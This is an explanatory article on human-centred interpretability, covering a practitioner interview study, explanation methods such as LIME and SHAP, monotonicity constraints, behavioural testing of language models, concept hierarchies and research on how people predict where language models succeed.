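# Open problems in human-centred interpretability: expectations, communication, scalable tools and support after deployment

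## What is human-centred interpretability, and which problems did practitioners report?

Interpretability is the study of how to make a machine-learning model's behaviour or inner workings understandable to people. Such a model learns its rules from examples, through a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs fit past cases with known outcomes. The finished model may predict well even though nobody, including the people who built it, can say why it gave a particular output. Human-centred interpretability starts with what people need to know to check a model, use it or contest its output, and examines whether the available explanations meet that need.

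In this field, an explanation is any information a person receives about why or how a model behaves as it does. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that the quality of an explanation depends on who receives it. A complete view of a model's internals can overwhelm one reader and satisfy another, depending on what each already knows and is trying to do. Many researchers use "explainability" to mean much the same as "interpretability", while Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, prefer "intelligibility", by which they mean that people should be able to understand and monitor a system as far as their own goals require.

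### One refusal, three explanations

A bank might use a model to score how likely loan applicants are to repay. The model's inputs, which practitioners call features, are facts about each applicant (income, existing debt, missed payments, length of residence). If the bank refuses a loan because the applicant scored below its cut-off, the applicant, an auditor and a data scientist at the bank may all want to know why. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar lending case to sort the explanation methods in an IBM toolkit by who would want them, because no single method suited everyone.

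The data scientist wants to find out whether the refusal points to a fault in the loan model. They start with a mental model, their own picture of how the system works, and use it to predict what the system will do. If they expect a longer residence to help an applicant but find that it hurt this one, either the loan model or their expectation is wrong. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach distinguish structural mental models, which capture how a system works inside, from functional ones, which are enough to use it. Someone repairing the loan model probably needs a structural mental model, while an applicant can manage with a functional one, such as knowing that less debt leads to a better score.

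A local explanation concerns one output, such as this refusal, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole. The most familiar local explanations are feature attributions, which score how much each feature contributed to the output. LIME, a widely used method, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum of the features to those outputs. The weights are the attribution scores. SHAP uses an idea from game theory, treating the features as players who jointly produced the output. It credits each feature with the average change in the output when that feature joins those already included, taken over every order in which the features could join. Both methods give the data scientist a ranked list of features. Experiments are needed to determine whether such lists lead people to better decisions.

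Auditors care more about the pattern across all applicants than about any one applicant, so they mostly need global explanations. In April 2026, the US Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators issued the non-binding *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. They use the term "effective challenge" for the auditor's work, meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing to get them fixed. The regulators suggest that when a model's theoretical construction is hard to evaluate, interpretability measures may be a more practical way to judge whether its design is sound.

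The applicant has a firmer entitlement under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a rule of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). A lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant of the right to request them. "You did not reach the qualifying score" does not count as a reason. Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. A letter can therefore satisfy the law without telling refused applicants what to change before applying again, which is what Arya and colleagues expect them to want most.

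The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons, and they amount to a simple feature attribution. For each feature $j$ the lender computes a shortfall

$$r_j = \bar{s}_j - s_j,$$

where $s_j$ is the number of points the applicant earned on that feature and $\bar{s}_j$ is the average for a comparison group. The largest shortfalls become the reasons. The group may be everyone who applied, or only the applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose our applicant earned 30 points for income, 12 for debt and 5 for length of residence, against a pass mark of 60. If applicants who barely passed averaged 32, 20 and 9, the shortfalls are 2, 8 and 4, and debt heads the list. If all applicants together averaged 45, 22 and 10, the shortfalls are 15, 10 and 5, and income does. The model and the application are the same in both cases. An attribution always answers "compared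 with whom?", and someone has to choose.

All of these explanations work from inputs and outputs. If the bank's model is a neural network, it turns the application into successive lists of numbers, called activations, before producing a score. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to detect a property from these activations. The simplest probe computes $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. An auditor could use a probe to test whether the activations contain information about applicants' sex even though the form doesn't include it. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

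### The interview study of 2020

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies about how they produce such explanations at work. The companies were in banking, health care, transport, social media, manufacturing and several other fields. Seventeen of the practitioners described themselves as data scientists or machine-learning engineers. The researchers began with acquaintances in industry and asked them to suggest others. The interviews averaged 52 minutes and covered when and why interpretability came up in a project, who took part and what was hard about it.

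Hong and Bertini each tagged passages in a subset of the interview transcripts with short descriptive codes, then compared their codes and agreed on a common structure. They then coded the remaining interviews, Hullman made an independent pass, and the three reviewed the tagged passages together. An interview study like this can show that a problem exists and how practitioners experience it, but not how common it is.

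The analysis produced three roles. Model builders design, test and install the model. Model breakers check it using knowledge the builders may lack. They include subject-matter experts, product managers who know what the business needs, and auditors who know the law. Model consumers use the output, as a bank representative does when handling a customer's application. One person can hold several roles. A refused applicant does not fit easily into any of them, and Liao and Varshney list people affected by a system as a separate group who need explanations. One interviewee, a data scientist in finance, said that when a loan is refused, the sales staff are often more curious about the reason than the customer is, because they would like to turn refusals into loans.

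Practitioners began interpretability work earlier than the research literature might suggest. During conceptualisation, before any model existed, builders chose features that would make sense to a subject expert. In heavily regulated industries, some worked with auditors to write a document justifying each feature in legal terms. During building, they tried the model on test cases, ranked features by importance and compared many candidate models. A consultant said that the top-ranked features were usually banal and that the interesting ones ranked around fifth or sixth. After deployment, practitioners had to understand everything around the model as well as the model itself. One data scientist described output that went wrong after a colleague had advised reusing the previous run's parameters. The tedious part was working out whether the model or the surrounding software was at fault, and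 then who should fix it. People also asked for explanations of individual outputs most often at this stage.

Hong and colleagues group the purposes of this work under three goals: validating and improving the model, supporting decisions and discovering things about the world, and building confidence and trust. As an example of the second goal, a data scientist at a social media company built a model of which users return, but mainly wanted to learn what was associated with returning; accuracy was secondary. When discussing trust, the interviewees talked about colleagues as much as about models. A data scientist in banking had spent years supplying plots and explanations to the legal, compliance and fair-lending teams. Once those teams trusted the work, they allowed more freedom in the choice of models.

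Hong and colleagues mainly conclude that interpretability, as the practitioners described it, is continuing, cooperative work in which builders, breakers and consumers compare their mental models with one another as well as with the machine. In their accounts, the standard for success depends on who is asking. Researchers had mostly treated interpretability as a property of a model, or of the match between a model and one person's mental model. A software engineer at a transport company said, "Interpretability is about communication between people, not necessarily just about person and model."

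Recruitment somewhat favoured this emphasis on cooperation, because the researchers invited people who had dealt with interpretability problems or who needed to communicate their models' results to others. Still, the accounts are specific and agree across very different industries, so it seems likely that the cooperative side is real and that earlier research had neglected it. Technical properties still matter. The same banking data scientist found LIME "highly volatile", with very different results from one run to the next, which is a defect whoever reads the output. Trust is also a risky goal, because an explanation can win over a compliance team without being right. A few interviewees implied that merely including an explanation reassured people, as a sign of due diligence, and one worried about organisations building assumptions on other assumptions because everyone nearby seemed confident.

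### The four problems

Hong and colleagues ended with four problems that existing tools did not solve. They chose these partly because researchers had given them little attention, so they are not necessarily the most serious problems.

The first problem is how to identify and represent what people expect of a model. These expectations came up in meetings, which were hard to schedule, and no interviewee mentioned a tool for collecting expectations. The head of machine learning at an internet company had found one workable format, the shape constraint, which is a rule such as "a higher grade average never lowers the score". When imposing such a rule badly hurts accuracy, there is a problem with either the rule or the data, and she lacked good debugging tools for finding out which. Clients' expectations can also be false, and the consultant called these false expectations "superstition".

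Practitioners also found it hard to communicate and summarise a model's behaviour. Builders spoke of a "curse of knowledge", meaning that they could not easily tell what their colleagues didn't know. Even when they could, they struggled to explain it, with or without charts. A research scientist who built models for oil pumps and power grids wanted a method of "presenting the predictions in a colloquial way".

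Interviewees had also tried tools from academic projects that were not robust enough to rely on, did not connect to their companies' systems, or could not handle the volume of data. A data engineer at a bank, whose job included catching errors after a change in the incoming data, complained that rerunning a model over two years of history could take several days. Builders constantly compared new versions of models with old ones, but had almost no tools designed for this.

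The last problem is support after deployment. A physician who builds hospital models said that once everyone is happy with a model, the engineers who will run it ask how to test it, debug it and keep checking that it works, and "that's where your tools really really fall short." Several interviewees wanted help with root-cause analysis, which means tracing an observed fault to the data, model, software or use that produced it.

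The study has limits beyond its size. Most interviewees were data scientists, so it was largely builders who described the needs of breakers and consumers, and no listed interviewee worked as an auditor. Hong and colleagues considered only models whose predictions a person reads, leaving out self-driving cars, warehouse robots and other systems that act with little or no human involvement. The interviewees' models also predate today's language models. They scored credit, flagged fraud, ranked advertisements, transcribed calls and predicted deaths in hospital.

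### What had changed by 2026

A loan score is one number computed from a fixed list of features. A language model takes in whatever its user types and writes open-ended text, so there may be no short list of features to rank and no single output to explain. In 2020, the consumers of a model often worked for the same company as its builders and could be invited to a meeting, but hardly any of the people who use language models or are affected by them will ever meet a builder. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists students, office workers, people looking for companionship and people translating into a second language among the users. It also includes people affected indirectly, such as a patient whose doctor takes notes with a language model.

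AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by operating software, widen the problem again because a whole course of action needs explaining. The main evidence is the agent transcript, which records the agent's messages, reasoning and actions during the task. The April 2026 guidance offers the bank's auditor little help with agents, because the Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators excluded generative and agentic AI as too new and changing too quickly.

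Most of the interviewees in 2020 wanted better tools for seeing how a neural network arrives at a prediction. Methods that read a language model's activations, such as probes, now partly meet this need, but a builder must still turn the readings into something that an auditor or an applicant can use.

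## How can an expectation be written so that a model can be checked against it?

A computer cannot check an expectation such as "better grades should help an applicant" until someone has stated it precisely. The statement must specify whether better grades should help every applicant or most of them, and whether they should help when nothing else about the application changes or on average across the people who happen to apply. Researchers have developed several written formats that require the writer to make such choices. A shape constraint limits how a model's score may move when an input changes. A behavioural test pairs particular inputs with the output they ought to produce. A concept hierarchy records which things people regard as alike, so that a checker can tell whether a model has confused similar things or very different ones.

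### Shape constraints

Monotonicity is the simplest shape constraint, and it is the kind that the head of machine learning interviewed by Hong and colleagues had found workable. A model $f$ is monotonically increasing in feature $d$ if, for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ that agree on every other feature,

$$x_d \ge x'_d \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \ge f(x').$$

Raising the feature may leave the score unchanged but must never lower it. The rule covers every possible input, including applicants unlike any in the training data. It applies only when all other features stay the same.

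A model trained in the ordinary way can easily break such rules. In *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, Wang and Gupta (2020) trained a small neural network on 19,064 examples to predict who would pass the American bar exam from undergraduate grade average and score on the law-school admission test (LSAT). Among people with an LSAT score of 15, the network predicted that those with a grade average of 2.7 were more likely to pass than those with a 3.5. Gradient-boosted trees had the same fault. The likely cause is that some combinations of grades and test scores are rare, so the model fits noise there. The fault could also arise without noise, and Wang and Gupta give the hypothetical example of a large university that gives every student a 2.7, including the strongest.

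They then trained a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, and required both curves to rise. It classified 94.97% of the test cases correctly, against 94.89% for both the neural network and the same kind of model without the constraints. The objectionable behaviour had not improved accuracy, and nobody looking only at accuracy would have noticed it.

Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2015), in *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*, enforce monotonicity with a model called a lattice. It is a table that stores the model's output at the corners of a grid of inputs and blends the corner values for any input in between. Take an admissions model with two inputs, grades $g$ and test score $t$, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the stored values are 0.10 when both are low, 0.50 for high grades only, 0.40 for a high test score only, and 0.90 when both are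 high. Then

$$f(g,t) = 0.10(1-g)(1-t) + 0.50\,g(1-t) + 0.40(1-g)t + 0.90\,gt.$$

An applicant in the middle on both gets a quarter of each corner, or 0.475. (Gupta and colleagues also use a faster blending rule, which would give 0.50 here. The check described next works for both.)

We can check whether the whole function is monotonic by comparing only the values at neighbouring corners. Suppose training on new data lowers the value at the last corner from 0.90 to 0.45.

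| Change in the applicant | Original table | Last corner lowered to 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Grades rise, test score low | 0.10 to 0.50, holds | 0.10 to 0.50, holds |
| Grades rise, test score high | 0.40 to 0.90, holds | 0.40 to 0.45, holds |
| Test score rises, grades low | 0.10 to 0.40, holds | 0.10 to 0.40, holds |
| Test score rises, grades high | 0.50 to 0.90, holds | 0.50 to 0.45, breaks |

The expectation about grades survives, and "a higher test score never lowers the result" fails. The slope shows where. In the altered table, the effect of a small rise in the test score is

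$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial t} = (1-g)(0.40-0.10) + g(0.45-0.50) = 0.30 - 0.35g,$$

which is negative only when $g$ is above about 0.86. A better test score still helps the middling applicant. Someone who tried the rule on a few typical cases would see it hold every time, although it fails for the applicants with the best grades.

The same expression shows why the corner check is exact. The slope is an average of two corner differences, with weights that are never negative, so if both differences are zero or more, the slope is too, everywhere. Each corner is also a possible input, so a violation between corners is a real violation. Gupta and colleagues prove this for any number of features. During training, the algorithm adjusts the corner values to reduce prediction error but may choose only values that satisfy the inequalities, so the finished model is guaranteed to meet the constraints.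 However, the table grows exponentially with the number of features. With two grid points for each of $D$ features, it has $2^D$ corners and, if every feature has a constraint, needs $D \cdot 2^{D-1}$ comparisons, which is 4 for two features and 524,288 for sixteen. About twenty features is the practical limit on one machine.

For an arbitrary neural network there is no such shortcut. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that deciding whether a trained network of a standard type (ReLU) is monotonic is co-NP-complete, so no method can be fast on every such network unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. The alternatives, as *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) describes, are to build the rule into the network's structure, to penalise violations during training, or to train freely and then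 run a solver on the result. Penalties give the least assurance that the network will follow the rule. In the monotonicity experiment of *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026), the paper's own method was the only penalty-like one that ended every training run with no violations. In a companion experiment on convexity, a rule about how a curve bends, a network with the rule built in always complied but fitted the data less closely.

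Constraining a model to meet a true expectation can improve its predictions, because the expectation adds information that the data lack. Gupta and colleagues trained a lattice on 8,000 pairs of business listings to decide whether the two listings described the same business. It was right on 81.9% of test pairs with the constraints and 81.4% without them, while a random forest, a strong general-purpose method, was right on 81.2%. They also tested a YouTube model that ranked videos to watch next. Twelve monotonicity constraints made it about half a percentage point worse on recorded clicks, but in live experiments it did better on measures of user engagement, though they give no figures for these. They attribute this to the recorded clicks covering only videos that the old system ranked highly, which the unconstrained model fitted by violating the constraints on other videos that the live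 system also had to rank.

Some shape constraints describe how people want the model to behave rather than what they believe about the world. The YouTube engineers could require that, other things equal, a fresher video never ranks lower, even if users tend to click on familiar ones. Wang and Gupta likewise treat "do not penalise good attributes" as a norm. They note that when historical decisions were biased, obeying the norm may lower accuracy on the historical data, and in that case the lower accuracy is not a reason to reject the norm.

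A rule that compares students with "everything else the same" is the wrong one for someone who means "students from poorer schools should do at least as well overall". Suppose a college's model gives students from poorer schools 0.3 if they have few hours of extracurricular activities and 0.8 if they have many, while students from richer schools get 0.2 and 0.7. Poorer-school students score higher at each activity level. But if four in five of them have few hours and four in five richer-school students have many, the average scores are 0.4 and 0.6, so richer-school students score higher overall. This is Simpson's paradox, and Wang and Gupta show that monotonicity limits it but cannot rule it out. The ratio of the richer-school average to the poorer-school average can be no greater than the largest factor by which any activity level is more common among richer-school students, which is four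 in this example.

A rule can also be wrong because it assumes that a score moves in only one direction as a feature increases. A used car loses value with age until it becomes a classic, and a video that nearly everyone has already watched makes a poor recommendation. Gupta and colleagues suggest a constraint for such cases that lets the score first rise and then fall. It requires at least three grid points for the feature.

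### Behavioural tests

Shape constraints do not transfer directly to models that read text, because a sentence has no numeric feature, such as a grade average, to raise or lower. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) borrowed a format from software engineering, where programmers check a program by comparing its outputs on chosen inputs with the outputs they expect. With their method, CheckList, a tester works through a list of language capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation, names and the order of events, and writes up to three types of test for each. They tried it on commercial models that label a text as positive, negative or neutral. The failure rates below are for Google's model in late 2019.

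A minimum functionality test is a set of simple inputs with known right answers. To test negation, Ribeiro and colleagues wrote a template with gaps for a negation, a positive verb and a thing, and filled them in every combination to get sentences like "I didn't love the food." The model should label these sentences negative, but it failed 76.4% of the time.

An invariance test changes part of an input that should not affect the model's output. For example, replacing one place name with another in a tweet to an airline should not change the label, but it did in 20.8% of cases.

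A directional expectation test changes an input in a way that should push the model's output in one direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. The model failed this test in 34.6% of cases, where a failure means that its sentiment score rose by more than 0.1. The testers chose that threshold, and a different one would give a different failure rate.

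Invariance and directional tests need no labelled data, because they compare two outputs with each other. Software engineers call such an expectation a metamorphic relation and write it as

$$R_{\text{in}}(x_1,\dots,x_n) \;\Rightarrow\; R_{\text{out}}(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)).$$

An expectation can be written as a rule that if inputs are related in one way, their outputs must be related in another. Monotonicity has this form. A lattice guarantees that the rule holds for all inputs, while a test checks it only on some. Ribeiro and colleagues found that commercial models correctly labelled sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but concluded only that the models were not unfair enough to fail a very simple test.

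Writing tests by hand is slow and depends on the tester's imagination, so later tools give part of the work to a language model. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced AdaTest, in which a language model proposes tests, a person validates and organises them, and those choices steer the next proposals. The person still decides what the right output is but no longer has to think of each case. In experiments on eight tasks, users were five to ten times more effective at finding faults with AdaTest than with existing approaches.

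The older format can also be used to test large language models. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) searched 1,024 papers, collected 191 metamorphic relations and ran 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, for a total of 561,267 tests. On average, 18% failed. In one case, GPT-4 judged that one sentence neither followed from another nor contradicted it, but after the tester paraphrased the input, it judged that the sentence did follow. The tester can tell that at least one of these answers is wrong without knowing which.

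That holds only if the paraphrase keeps the original meaning. When Cho and colleagues checked 937 violations by hand, about 60% were faults in the model. The rest were false alarms, mostly because the relations don't always hold in natural language, where swapping in a synonym, for example, can change the meaning. A person or program has to judge whether each pair of sentences means the same thing, whereas no such judgement is needed to tell that a grade average of 3.5 is higher than 2.7.

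Tools for testing conversational agents involve people even less. *AdaT²* (2026) describes IntellAgent, which derives its tests from the policies in an agent's system prompt, the standing instructions written by its operator. The AdaT² tool instead builds tests from statements in the agent's own replies in earlier conversations, on the assumption that the agent follows its policy most of the time. This means nobody has to put an expectation into words. But if an airline's agent misstated the refund rules in nearly every conversation, the error would become the standard, and the tests could flag only the rare conversations in which the agent got the rules right. The approach is useful for finding inconsistency, but it no longer compares the agent's behaviour with what anyone expected.

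### Concept hierarchies

Shape constraints and behavioural tests sort outcomes into pass and fail, but people also have expectations about how bad a mistake is. A driving system that mistakes a truck for a bus will probably still behave sensibly, while one that mistakes it for the sky may not. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to motivate a method that compares a model's uncertainty with a hierarchy of concepts that people have already agreed on.

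The hierarchy is a graph in which each node is a concept and each link leads from a specific concept to a broader one, with no loops. For CIFAR-100, a collection of very small photographs, the graph comes with the data. It has 121 nodes: 100 classes such as rose and truck, 20 broader groups, and a single root.

1. Copy the graph and set the value of every node to zero.
2. Run the model on the photograph and write the probability of each class on the matching node.
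3. Work upwards from the bottom level, adding to each node the values of its children.

Suppose a model outputs rose 0.5, tulip 0.25, poppy 0.125 and apple 0.125 for a photograph of a rose. The value of the flower node is the sum of the flower probabilities, 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875 (the other two flower classes, orchid and sunflower, have probability 0). The fruit and vegetables node has a value of 0.125 from the apple, and the root has a value of 1. For another rose photograph, the same model outputs rose 0.5, apple 0.25, elephant 0.125 and truck 0.125. The top answer and the list of probabilities are the same, but the flower node's value is only 0.5, and the rest is spread over three unrelated groups. In the first case, the model has in effect recognised a flower, with uncertainty about the species.

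Boggust and colleagues define three metrics on these summed values. The first, abstraction match, measures how much the model's uncertainty falls one level up the hierarchy. They measure uncertainty as entropy, $H = -\sum v \log v$, which is zero when one node has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. With logarithms to base 2, both rose photographs have an entropy of 1.75 at the class level. For the first photograph, entropy drops to about 0.54 at the group level, a match of 1.21, so the hierarchy accounts for roughly 69% of the uncertainty. For the second, it stays at 1.75, so the match is zero.

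Concept co-confusion measures how often a model divides its probability between two concepts. It adds up the entropy of the two concepts' values across all inputs, then divides by the total that even splits would give. On a single input, values of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.97, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.47. High co-confusion between concepts far apart in the graph means that the model treats them as related but people do not.

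Subgraph preference is the share of inputs for which the highest value in one region of the graph exceeds the highest value in another. For instance, one region could contain all the specific answers to a question and the other all the general ones.

The first of three case studies applied the method to an image classifier that was right on 67.7% of the CIFAR-100 test photographs. In nearly half of its decisions, the model settled on a single class or at least a single group, and these decisions contained only 18% of its mistakes. For almost a quarter of the photographs, its predictions were spread over four or more separate concepts, and these contained half of the mistakes. Most errors were therefore not confusions between closely related classes. But for photographs of babies, boys, girls, men and women, grouping the classes as "people" removed 74% of the uncertainty.

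Some of the mismatches came more from the hierarchy than from the model. For one photograph, the classifier split its probability between shark, whale and dolphin. CIFAR-100 puts sharks in a different group from whales and dolphins because sharks are fish, but in a photograph 32 pixels wide, all three look like grey shapes in water. The dataset's designers also required every group to have exactly five members, so they divided vehicles arbitrarily between two groups.

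In the second study, three language-model specialists examined how specific a model's answers are, using five older models from the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families. The existing test compares the probability of one specific correct answer with that of one general answer. Boggust and colleagues instead used WordNet, a large database of English words and their relations, which provided more than 1,500 concepts for occupations alone. On questions about locations, the larger BERT model favoured the specific answer 42% of the time under the old test, and 97% of the time when any specific answer could compete with any general one. The specialists also found that, when asked for the profession of the musician Push Button, a composer, a model favoured wrong answers such as "magician", but all of its probability was on kinds of artist. The old test would have marked such answers wrong. One specialist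 proposed generating answers by giving the most specific concept that passes a confidence threshold, in this case "artist".

The third study examined a dataset instead of a model. Four medical experts audited MIMIC-III, a set of hospital notes that developers use to train systems for assigning diagnosis and procedure codes. Two of the experts assigned codes at hospitals, and two oversaw the code system at national health organisations. The hierarchy was ICD-9, an edition of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, with 21,116 nodes. Human-assigned codes on 3,372 notes stood in for model outputs. The experts could start from the broadest categories and work down without reading thousands of notes. They found many heart and metabolic diseases and very few codes for pregnancy and childbirth. That mix suits a large general hospital but would be poor training data for a model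 meant for a maternity clinic. They also found too many codes for "unspecified" conditions. A hospital coder called that "a no, no", because coders must be as specific as the record allows and insurers may refuse vague claims. The World Health Organization had made the next edition of the classification more specific.

In these studies, experts found plausible problems that they could act on, but the evidence is too limited to tell whether the method finds more problems than another would. Only seven experts took part, in conversations of 30 to 60 minutes, and Boggust and colleagues did not compare their tool with an alternative.

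The method also assumes that a model's uncertainty reveals its concepts, which the case studies do not test. Boggust and colleagues reason that if a model often splits its probability between apples and other fruit, and rarely between apples and motorcycles, it has learned something like the concept of fruit. But the method reveals less as a model becomes more accurate and confident. A model that puts 0.99 on "apple" for every apple leaves almost nothing to measure, and they acknowledge that the method cannot judge models that are confidently right. Uncertainty can also have other sources. A photograph may contain two objects, and the word "professional" received some probability on all 4,994 occupation prompts, perhaps because people so often write "she is a professional" without naming a job. Boggust and colleagues reply that the source does not matter, since the uncertainty shows where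 the model draws its boundaries and how it will behave. This is reasonable as a claim about future behaviour but weaker as a claim about learned concepts, and they suggest reading concepts from the model's internal activations as a possible next step.

### Can experts say what they expect, and do they agree?

All these formats need a person who can say what the model should do. Ribeiro and colleagues gathered some evidence on this by giving 18 people with experience in language processing two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Six worked unaided, six received a short list of capabilities to consider, and six received the list plus templates for generating examples.

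| | Unaided | With list | With list and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Faults worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list accounted for most of the increase in faults found. The people working unaided presumably also expected the model to understand "before" and "after", but none of them wrote a test for it. A session with the Microsoft team behind a commercial sentiment model had a similar result. The team already had purpose-built benchmarks, including one for negation, but in about five hours with CheckList it thought of roughly 30 tests and discovered many unknown faults. The groups in the experiment were small and wrote only the simplest type of test, but the differences between them were large. People seem to hold many more expectations than they state when asked an open question, and a simple prompt seems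 to bring out a good part of the rest.

But prompting has limits. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes a revised version of AdaTest with a "Not sure" option for testers who cannot say whether the model's output is right. Boggust and colleagues concede that a concept graph suits formal knowledge, such as a disease classification, but is poorly suited to the tacit knowledge clinicians acquire through practice. Engineers who do not know whether a feature should raise or lower the score may fit a straight line to the data and use its direction as the rule. Gupta and colleagues warn that this can mislead when features are correlated.

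The assumption that people agree on what to expect is more doubtful. In the MIMIC-III audit, one hospital coder found the mix of code types on individual notes as expected, and the other thought the tilt towards heart disease was natural for a large hospital. The managers responsible for codes nationwide worried that the same tilt left out specialist departments. None of them was mistaken, but they had different uses in mind, like the builders, breakers and consumers whom Hong and colleagues describe negotiating over what a model should do. A single graph can represent the health organisation's standard, one hospital's practice or one doctor's view, and somebody has to choose among them before entering any probabilities.

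Shape constraints make agreement look easier than it is, because they fix the direction of an effect but not its size. Two members of a scholarship committee may both accept that neither higher grades nor a lower family income should ever hurt an applicant. A lattice model can satisfy both rules. If the members disagree about how large a gap in grades a low income should make up for, the model will pass both rules whichever answer it has learned.

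## What do people expect of a language model, and can it be measured?

A scholarship model returns one score, so even committee members who disagree about it can list what should raise or lower it. When a user asks a language model for a cover letter, many different letters could be good in different ways. The user may want a short letter, a funny one, or one that leaves out a particular job, often without saying so. Other users want entirely different kinds of text, such as recipes. No list of required outputs could cover all of this, and formal constraints and tests help only where someone already knows what to check.

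Researchers have tried to infer people's expectations from their guesses about which questions a model will get right, their complaints after a disappointing reply, and the way they reason about a task themselves. Developers have also begun publishing rules to tell people what to expect.

### Guessing where a model will succeed

People can't test a language model on everything before relying on it, so they ask a few questions and generalise from the answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) set out to measure how people do this. They define a human generalisation function, $b(x \mid x', f)$, as a person's belief that model $f$ will answer question $x$ correctly after the person has seen its answer to another question, $x'$.

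Respondents recruited online estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions left the estimate unchanged, so the researchers ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, an older language model, to predict which pairs would lead people to revise their estimates, and showed respondents more pairs of that kind.

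The final dataset had 18,972 examples. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, the trained BERT told them apart 81% of the time. People therefore seem to generalise in fairly regular ways. Wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right ones did.

These beliefs matter because users choose what to ask. A benchmark measures accuracy on a fixed set of questions, but the accuracy that a user experiences is

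$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x)),$$

where $t$ is 1 if the model answers $x$ correctly and 0 if it does not, and $h$ is the share of the user's questions that are $x$. Since $h$ depends on what the user believes about the model, a better model can give worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do arithmetic and nothing else, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who recognises the limits of the arithmetic model gives it only arithmetic, and every answer is right. If the same user sees the other model solve hard calculus problems and assumes that it can do all mathematics, they will give it all three kinds of question. With equal numbers of each, a third of the answers will be wrong, although this model matches or beats the simpler one on every single question.

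To look for this effect in real models, they compared the answers of eight models with BERT's estimates of what people would believe. With $y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each question contributes

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b) = yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b).$$

A model scores higher when confidence is high for questions it answers correctly and low for those it gets wrong. The number $\alpha$ sets how much doubt about wrong answers counts relative to confidence in right ones. It corresponds to a user who gives the model a question only if the chance of a right answer seems to be at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which is 50% for $\alpha = 1$ and 99% for $\alpha = 99$. Vafa and colleagues rescaled the totals to run from 0 to 1. Three of the eight models scored as follows.

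| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models for a user with a 50% threshold and the worst for a user with a 99% threshold. This is probably because a capable model answers most sample questions correctly, which raises people's expectations for related questions, including the ones it will fail. Llama-2, for example, worked out an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic.

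The reversal is small, though. At the 99% threshold, the score almost entirely reflects people's doubt about the questions the model got wrong. All eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, so people would have given those questions roughly a 60% chance of success whichever model was answering. The figures also come from only 500 sampled pairs, and BERT simulated the users, so no user actually decided what to give GPT-4.

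The evidence that people misjudge where a model will succeed is firmer. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and did no better on the problems people find easy than on those they find hard. Yet the 911 people who predicted its performance expected it to do worse on the harder problems. Their expectations fell with difficulty about half as steeply as those of another group predicting a human's performance. They also lowered their opinion of ChatGPT most after it failed an easy problem.

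In a longer experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people made 60 choices between a human and an AI and learned each time whether their pick had succeeded. The human did better on easy problems and the AI on hard ones, so the best policy was to divide the work. By the end, 34% of participants gave every problem to the AI when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when the same AI was presented as a "black box". Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments support the account of how people generalise, but they don't show whether this generalisation causes more harm with stronger models, because they tested one model's results at a time.

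These models are old, but newer ones show the same pattern. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes models that pass one test of a concept but fail another that would be easy for a person who understood it. For example, a model can define metaphor but fail to recognise one. Asking the model what it can do may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models from three families estimated their chances of success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them, and every model overestimated its success rate.

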